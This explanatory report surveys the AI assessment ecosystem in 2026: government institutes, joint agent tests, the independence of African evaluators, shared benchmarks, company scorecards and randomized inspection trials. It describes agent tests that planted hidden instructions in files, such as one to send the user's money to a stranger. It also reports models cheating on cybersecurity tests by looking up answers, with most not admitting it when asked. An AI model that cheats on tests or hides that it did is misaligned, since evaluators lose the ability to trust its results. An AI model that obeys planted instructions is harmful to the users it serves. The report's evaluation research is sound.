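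Public budgets vary widely. The UK's institute put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025, whereas Congress gave the institute's American counterpart at most $10 million in 2024. The draft Great American AI Act proposes $100 million a year, which would be a large increase.

### The joint government tests

Governments can also pool their evaluators. Ten governments, counting the EU as one, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has published three joint tests.

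| Exercise | Who led | Who ran models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | The leads | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | The leads and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on harmful requests in ten languages, plus cybersecurity tests |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) | The leads, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office | Whether agents leak private data or help with fraud, in nine languages, plus cybersecurity tests |

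The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) calls the first one a proof of concept. On one benchmark in that exercise, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

For the second exercise, described in the network's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Models sometimes responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer but still gave part of the instructions.

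*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the third exercise tested agents. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to publish a list of tweets when one of them included a password. The tools were simulated, so no money could actually be sent and no passwords leaked. An agent that refused a harmless task also failed, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

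The UK led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents the Office's role as a contribution of technical expertise.

Automated scoring was a serious weakness. Adan and colleagues report that in the second exercise, the model that scored the answers disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. In the third exercise, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of one of the two scoring models claimed support only for English.

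Errors this large can make an agent seem to behave differently in two languages when it doesn't. Suppose an agent acts safely in a share *t* of tasks, and the scorer gives the wrong verdict in a share *e* of them, whether the agent was safe or not. The measured safety rate is

*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*.

If an agent is safe 90% of the time and the automated scorer errs 5% of the time, the measured safety rate is 86%. If the scorer errs 30% of the time in another language, the measured rate there is 66%, even though the agent is just as safe. The joint exercises could catch such errors because people also checked the answers. An assessor who relied on the scorer alone to save money would probably report that the agent was much less safe in the second language.

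The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, where its members showed one another new tools. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has also finished its first guide to best practice. But Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after the one in July 2025, so the published results all cover models from 2025 or earlier.

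### Who designs the tests and who controls the resources

An institute can help with a joint test without being able to run one itself. Adan and colleagues studied this difference in twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They searched more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept the projects with enough public documentation. Three researchers coded each project separately, then settled their disagreements.

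They mainly asked who had authority over the test's design, including the harms, tasks and scoring, and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. They also looked at the terms of access and whether the test suited its purpose. Finally, they judged how independent the African participants were by whether those participants could choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and carry on without anyone's permission.

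| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the second joint exercise | Others | Others | None |
| Kenya in the third joint exercise | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | African teams | Others | Partial |
| InkubaLM (Lelapa AI's language model) | African team | Shared | Partial |
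| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) and SAfriSenti (the mood of tweets) | African teams | African teams | High |
| Georgia Tech's medical test and Barcelona's fetal ultrasound study | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| A critique of OpenAI's HealthBench and a review of AI in universities | African-led teams | No resources needed | Over the critique or review only |

Teams that controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. Uhura is the clearest example. An African research community translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and published the results. But the team relied on free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models, several Uhura authors worked at the company, and the team could see only the models' inputs and outputs.

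More computing power alone would not have made every team independent. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, or perhaps $100 in rental fees. The Barcelona team trained its model on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for that study, but its ten co-authors from African institutions were credited only with collecting images. Those co-authors lacked authority over the study and perhaps the staff to run it, rather than expensive hardware. Tests of frontier agents can cost far more, so these examples don't show that computing power is unimportant.

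Adan and colleagues coded every institute's role in each of the three joint exercises, which gave 29 records because the United States skipped the third exercise. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three, while Kenya and Canada had no recorded model runs. Canada is a rich country, so poverty can't fully explain the difference.

Kenya's role in the joint testing grew. In the second exercise it marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third it also wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guide. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design without leading, only Kenya's did not run models.

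The study's finding is partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge. Their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test, so a team without its own resources could hardly score "high". They also counted a charitable grant as the team's own resource, but counted free credits that a provider could withdraw as outside or only partial control. This distinction is reasonable, but Sunbird, one of only two projects in the "high" group, relied on a grant and would have contradicted the pattern if they had counted grants as outside control.

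The evidence also comes from published documents, which may leave out work that a participant did and can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or was happy to specialise. The twelve projects are not a representative sample, and two of them are also among the joint exercises, so the second half of the study is not a fully independent check on the first.

The researchers recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead part of the work, and have the right to publish separately and keep using the tools. They also want funding that continues after a project ends. None of the company access programmes they reviewed renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

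There is a reasonable case for letting one institute run everything, because ten institutes using ten different set-ups may mistake differences between the set-ups for differences between languages. But the lead institute could run the main test while each participant reran a sample of it. The results would stay comparable, and Kenya would gain some practice in running tests and a way to check Singapore's work.

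### When everyone relies on the same test

A common benchmark makes results comparable, but it also gives developers a target. They can train a model on its public questions, either deliberately or by accident, when the training data includes a web page containing them. The score then rises even if the model is no safer.

A model can also look up the answers during the test. The security firm Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others took the answers from files in the test system. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but made four models cheat more.

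NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from another set of runs, so the rate may depend heavily on the models, the set-up and how carefully reviewers check the logs. But Dreadnode's result is not isolated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

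Evaluators usually keep test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Gray Swan and MLCommons both do this, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models on exclusive data. A hidden set can also reveal whether a model was trained on the public one. If a model gives safe answers to 95% of the public prompts but only 85% of equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably learned the public prompts.

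Keeping test questions private has two drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions' quality, so an independent reviewer should see at least a sample. And an assessor who tests a model through its developer's interface reveals the questions to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but replacing some of the questions after each round is safer.

A fault in a shared test can also mislead everyone who uses it. Suppose each of three assessors has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they use separate tests and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³ = 2.7%. If they all use the same test and so make the same errors, the chance is 30%. Separate tests are never completely independent, because their writers read the same papers, so the real benefit is smaller. But many users are more likely to notice a bug in shared open software,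 and one repair fixes it for all of them.

Whoever supplies a test also decides what it measures. Kenyan researchers argued that HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. A hospital in Nairobi could therefore pick the model with the best score and still get poor advice about malaria. Gray Swan's nine risk areas include biological weapons, bias and data protection, but none obviously covers overlooking a patient's allergies.

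Several rival tests would help with all of these problems, but each costs money, and scores from different tests are harder to compare. A sensible compromise is to share the software and log format but have different organisations write the questions and scorers. A group of hospitals could write its allergy test in Inspect, keep the patients' notes private, and have nurses check a sample of the automated scores in every language its patients use.

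## How to tell whether an ecosystem works

Nurses can find out whether one test works by checking a sample of its automated scores. It is much harder to find out whether assessors, standards, licences and shared tools together make AI safer. People tend to answer with whatever is easiest to count, such as the number of audits, and so mix up four separate questions.

| Question | A way to measure it | What the measure misses |
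|---|---|---|
| Was this assessment sound? | Whether a second team with the same access reaches the same conclusion | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Is this assessor reliable? | The share of planted flaws it finds, and how often it raises a false alarm | Kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant |
| Is the ecosystem complete? | The share of important developers and risks that a qualified assessor covers | Whether those assessments are any good |
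| Has harm fallen? | The difference in harm between assessed organisations and similar ones left out by chance | Catastrophes too rare to show up |

A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a reliable assessor correctly reports that the hospital's summariser misses too many allergies. If nobody makes the supplier fix it, patients are no safer. The number of missed allergies could also fall without any assessment, if the supplier happened to switch to a better model.

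### Counting the parts

The most common tests of an ecosystem check whether all its parts are present. CDEI's 2021 roadmap named six priority areas: demand for assurance, the market that supplies it, standards, a skilled profession, regulation and independent researchers. They make a good checklist for a government, partly because a ministry thinking only about industry might forget the researchers. But all six are inputs, so a country could make progress on every one without anyone knowing whether its AI systems had become safer.

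Market counts are an even narrower measure. DSIT estimated that the British AI assurance market in 2024 had 524 companies, 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services). It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down.

The same document gives a figure of 161 firms, from an analysis DSIT published in November 2024. The smaller figure counts assurance firms based in the UK and the larger one counts companies operating in the market, so the difference between them doesn't show that the market tripled.

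These figures can inform a minister about jobs, but they are almost no help in judging safety, because a worthless audit adds as much to revenue as a good one at the same price. DSIT admits that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm.

Most of these companies also do work other than independently checking frontier AI. DSIT says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialist organisations assessing frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Anyone relying only on the figure of 12,500 would badly overestimate how many people could audit OpenAI.

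Brundage and colleagues would prefer public reports, at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity exists and how good it is. They also suggest a public tracker of each developer's safety policies, lead auditor and the latest conclusions. Unlike a revenue figure, the tracker would make gaps in coverage obvious.

### The nine dimensions in December 2026

In January, Brundage and colleagues compared the assessment of frontier AI with a mature regime on nine dimensions. Where they found nothing published, they relied on their own experience. The last two columns update their comparison to December.

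| Dimension | January 2026 | What has changed | What has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | METR publishes long reviews and has listed important evidence it can't discuss | Companies still redact some of the most informative evidence, and reports follow no common format |
| Access | Mostly what any customer gets | Outside teams work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company sets the terms and can end them |
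| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | Some assessments last months and draw on interviews and internal data | Nobody has a proven test for hidden bad intentions |
| Standardisation | Proposals and one-off contracts | Transluce plans to report its working conditions against AEF-1 | Embedded work has no agreed standard, and terms differ widely |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | METR has an ongoing team at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots are temporary, and old findings don't lapse automatically when a model changes |
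| Scope | Mainly what models can do | METR and Apollo look at internal use and monitoring | Safety culture gets little attention |
| Scale | A few willing developers | Six American companies have agreed to hire auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 | The six companies' promise is voluntary, and no Chinese or European developer has joined it |
| Independence | Assessors depend on companies' goodwill | METR can publish conclusions from its embedded work at Anthropic without a veto | Companies still choose their assessors |
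| Maturity of the ecosystem | A few small specialist groups and government institutes | Accenture has entered the field, and California and Connecticut have passed laws to designate assessors | Neither state's scheme is running yet |

Access has improved the most, which has also widened the scope, while independence has improved the least. Most of the gain in scale has been promised but not yet achieved, and it should be given little weight until the new auditors have finished some audits.

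The table also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal mainly for developers that keep their models' weights private. But open models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). An ecosystem could score well on all nine dimensions and still have little control over those models.

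More seriously, none of the nine dimensions covers whether anyone acts on a finding. In 2026, at least one government became willing to delay a release while it ran tests. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities.

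Outsiders can't judge how good those tests are. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). In October its AI task force commissioned a report on the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Publishing that report would help, particularly if it explained how the government reached its conclusions.

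### What company scorecards measure

Better grades on company scorecards might suggest that the ecosystem around the companies is working. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

For the July edition, the institute used public documents and a survey to collect evidence on nine companies until 3 June. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade for each area they reviewed. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

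| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

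The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to reward, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions, and when it stopped, its grade fell from a D to an F. Readers can't tell how much of that fall came from weaker safety practices and how much from disclosing less.

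The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It left out how well companies protect their models' weights, because they disclose so little about it. It also keeps each of the seven reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they agreed. A C could mean that all seven gave the company a C, or that some gave it a B and others a D.

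Some indicators measure opinions more than practice. For example, one is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject the statement and still run excellent tests.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, has the narrower aim of scoring what developers disclose about their main models, using 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 13 companies' scores formed three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, and IBM scored highest (Stanford University, 2025).

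The two averages aren't strictly comparable. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, the researchers changed their criteria in 2025 and made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time. If those four averaged 20 points, for example, the other nine would have averaged (13 × 40 − 4 × 20) / 9 = 49, and adding the newcomers would account for about half of the 18-point fall. But some established companies' scores did drop a long way. Meta's went from 60 to 31, which is hard to attribute entirely to stricter criteria.

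Even perfect scorecards would be only indirect evidence of whether the ecosystem works. Only three of the Safety Index's 37 indicators deal directly with outside testing: independent review of a company's evaluations, testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. A company can therefore earn a good grade through its own efforts, with hardly any outside assessors. Better assessors might lower grades for a while by uncovering problems that companies had missed or hidden. A company that shows an embedded team its most sensitive records under a confidentiality agreement also gains little on an index of public disclosure.

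Scorecards are better at catching broken promises. The Safety Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. That reading was fair in July, but the index's evidence predates the embedded evaluators and the White House Accord. The next edition will better show whether they have changed anything.

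### Why harm is hard to measure

Catastrophes are too rare for us to judge an ecosystem by whether AI does less harm, just as they are too rare to show a regulator which verifiers are lax. If six developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of ten years without one.

The problem with counting more common harms is that better reporting makes them look worse. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and companies report 10% of them, or 100. If a new law then cuts incidents to 800 a year and gets companies to report 25% of them, the official count doubles to 200 even though AI has become safer.

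In the late 1980s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. Reports of injuries at similar plants then more than doubled, according to the Daily Herald. Likewise, if reported AI incidents rise in the year after California publishes its first summary, the cause could be better reporting, more incidents or both.

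Comparing companies that have outside assessors with companies that don't can be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. OSHA often inspects workplaces because of a recent accident or complaint, so inspected workplaces may look more dangerous than the rest even if inspections help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary statistical corrections for such differences can produce highly inaccurate results. With AI, the comparison may instead make assessment look more effective than it is, because companies that volunteer for it are probably more careful to begin with.

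### California's random inspections

Random selection can solve the problem of comparing unlike companies. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some high-injury workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this random selection to test whether inspections prevent injuries.

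The researchers matched each of 409 workplaces that the agency had picked at random to inspect between 1996 and 2006 with a workplace in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Then they compared how injuries changed in the two groups. If injuries fell from ten to eight at an inspected workplace and from ten to nine at its match, they would credit the inspection with preventing one injury.

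The study measured injuries by counting workers' compensation claims, which employees file when they get hurt. It didn't rely on companies' own injury records because inspections may make those records more complete.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others (95% confidence interval: 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, though that figure is extrapolated from 409 workplaces to the whole country.

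The study wasn't quite a true experiment. The researchers didn't have the list the agency had drawn its names from, so they had to choose the comparison workplaces themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a workplace on the list. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate". It counted it in the study's favor that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

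A larger study avoided the problem of the missing list. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA used a lottery to decide which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being selected cut injuries that required time off work by 3% over about four years, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

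That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because some chosen workplaces were never inspected and 24% of those not chosen were inspected in the following three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over the next five years. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would help most.

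*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and also found fewer injuries at inspected workplaces, by 25% (3% to 43%). Many of those studies did not select workplaces for inspection at random, so the smaller American figures are probably a better guide to the effect of inspection alone.

### A lottery for AI assessments

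Thousands of hospitals and businesses use AI, and the shortage of assessors gives governments a good reason to use lotteries to test whether assessment works. If 800 hospitals want their AI summarisers assessed and assessors can handle 400 this year, a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first, and the other 400 become the comparison group until their turn comes. A lottery among six frontier developers would show almost nothing, because one unusual company could determine the result.

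Nurses would then check a random sample of summaries at all 800 hospitals, whether or not an assessor had visited. These checks would serve the same purpose as the compensation claims in California, because the count of mistakes wouldn't depend on how well each hospital reports its own.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose the systems leave out an allergy 2% of the time, and an assessment cuts that by a tenth, to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the nurses would have to check about 73,000 summaries in each group, or roughly 180 per hospital. Differences between hospitals would raise the number. That is a lot of work, but a health service could manage it and would learn whether assessments help before making them compulsory.

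Inside a frontier developer, the lottery could pick training runs or test environments instead of companies. An outside team might check containment in a random half of them, and researchers could later search all the logs for escapes. Staff would probably copy good ideas from the checked half to the rest, which would make the checks look less useful than they were.

A regulator should also keep assigning some assessments at random after the trial ends. Sending assessors only where it expects trouble may prevent more harm this year, as the OSHA study suggests, but it would leave the regulator without a comparison group.

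### Tests that could start now

Assessors and companies don't have to wait for a lottery to find out whether assessments are any good.

A company could plant flaws and see whether its auditor finds them, much as proficiency tests check laboratories. The flaws could be in the model or elsewhere, such as a missing day of monitoring records or a wrong figure in a draft risk report. An outside body should choose the flaws, because a company that wanted a flattering result would choose obvious ones. That body should also include cases with no flaw, because an auditor who flags everything would find every planted flaw.

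One round of this test gives only a rough estimate of an auditor's detection rate. If an auditor finds eight of ten flaws, the estimated rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Assessors could reach 100 flaws sooner by pooling their results, though the pooled rate would describe the field rather than any single firm.

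Repeat audits test whether a conclusion depends on who did the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access as the first and checking whether the two agree. The second auditor shouldn't know what the first concluded. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating would be a good candidate for a repeat audit, because much of the evidence for it is secret.

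Raw agreement between auditors can mislead when most companies pass. If two auditors each passed 90% of companies at random, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An observed agreement rate of 85% would then be barely better than chance.

Comparing two audits can also show roughly how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 12 serious flaws and the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all flaws, there are about 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, so they both missed about four. This assumes that the two teams work independently. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the number missed will be higher.

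Somebody also has to check whether companies fix what auditors find. For each serious finding, the auditor could record the date, the promised repair and the result of a later retest. Auditors could start with the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring in October. The useful measure is the share of serious findings whose repairs pass a retest by the deadline. Auditors could inflate this share by recommending only easy repairs, so a second team should sometimes check how they rate severity.

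After a serious incident, investigators could ask whether any assessor had examined the safeguard that failed. If nobody had, the ecosystem has a gap in coverage. If an assessor had examined and approved it, there is a problem with the assessor or the method. Counting incidents doesn't distinguish between these two failures, which need different remedies.

### When activity passes for safety

Sceptics think much of this activity reassures people without protecting them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that buyers can't tell a trustworthy system from one whose maker only appears responsible. Careful companies therefore can't charge more for their extra work, and cheap imitations crowd them out. Most assessments also measure what a model produces in a test, and few follow what happens to people who use it. The group proposes a new kind of certification to solve this, but its certificates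 could face the same criticisms.

An audit that creates false confidence can be worse than no audit. Suppose a summariser leaves out an allergy 2% of the time, and nurses who don't trust it catch half of the omissions, so doctors see a faulty summary 1% of the time. An audit leads the supplier to cut omissions to 1.5%, but the hospital sees the certificate and tells the nurses to stop checking. Doctors now see a faulty summary 1.5% of the time, which puts patients in more danger even though the audit was sound and the product improved.

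Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether outside checking works. Audits in Gujarat under the old system were little more than a formality, while inspections in California prevented injuries. But California's inspectors worked for a government that could punish employers, and most AI assessors do not work for a body with that power.

AI assessment has already led developers to fix problems that government testers found, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its own report. These corrections arguably demanded little of the companies. It would be stronger evidence that assessment works if a company delayed a profitable launch or abandoned a training run because of an outside finding. The delay to GPT-5.6 comes closest, but OpenAI was responding to a government request, and the public doesn't know what the assessment found.

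The sceptics would be wrong if auditors found most of the subtle flaws that others had planted, companies fixed them even when it was expensive, and organisations chosen for assessment by lottery had less harm than those not chosen. They would be right if the number of audits kept growing while detection rates stayed flat and the lottery showed no difference in harm. Nobody has yet published enough of these figures to settle the question, though the industry sells £1 billion of assurance a year in Britain alone and could afford to collect them.
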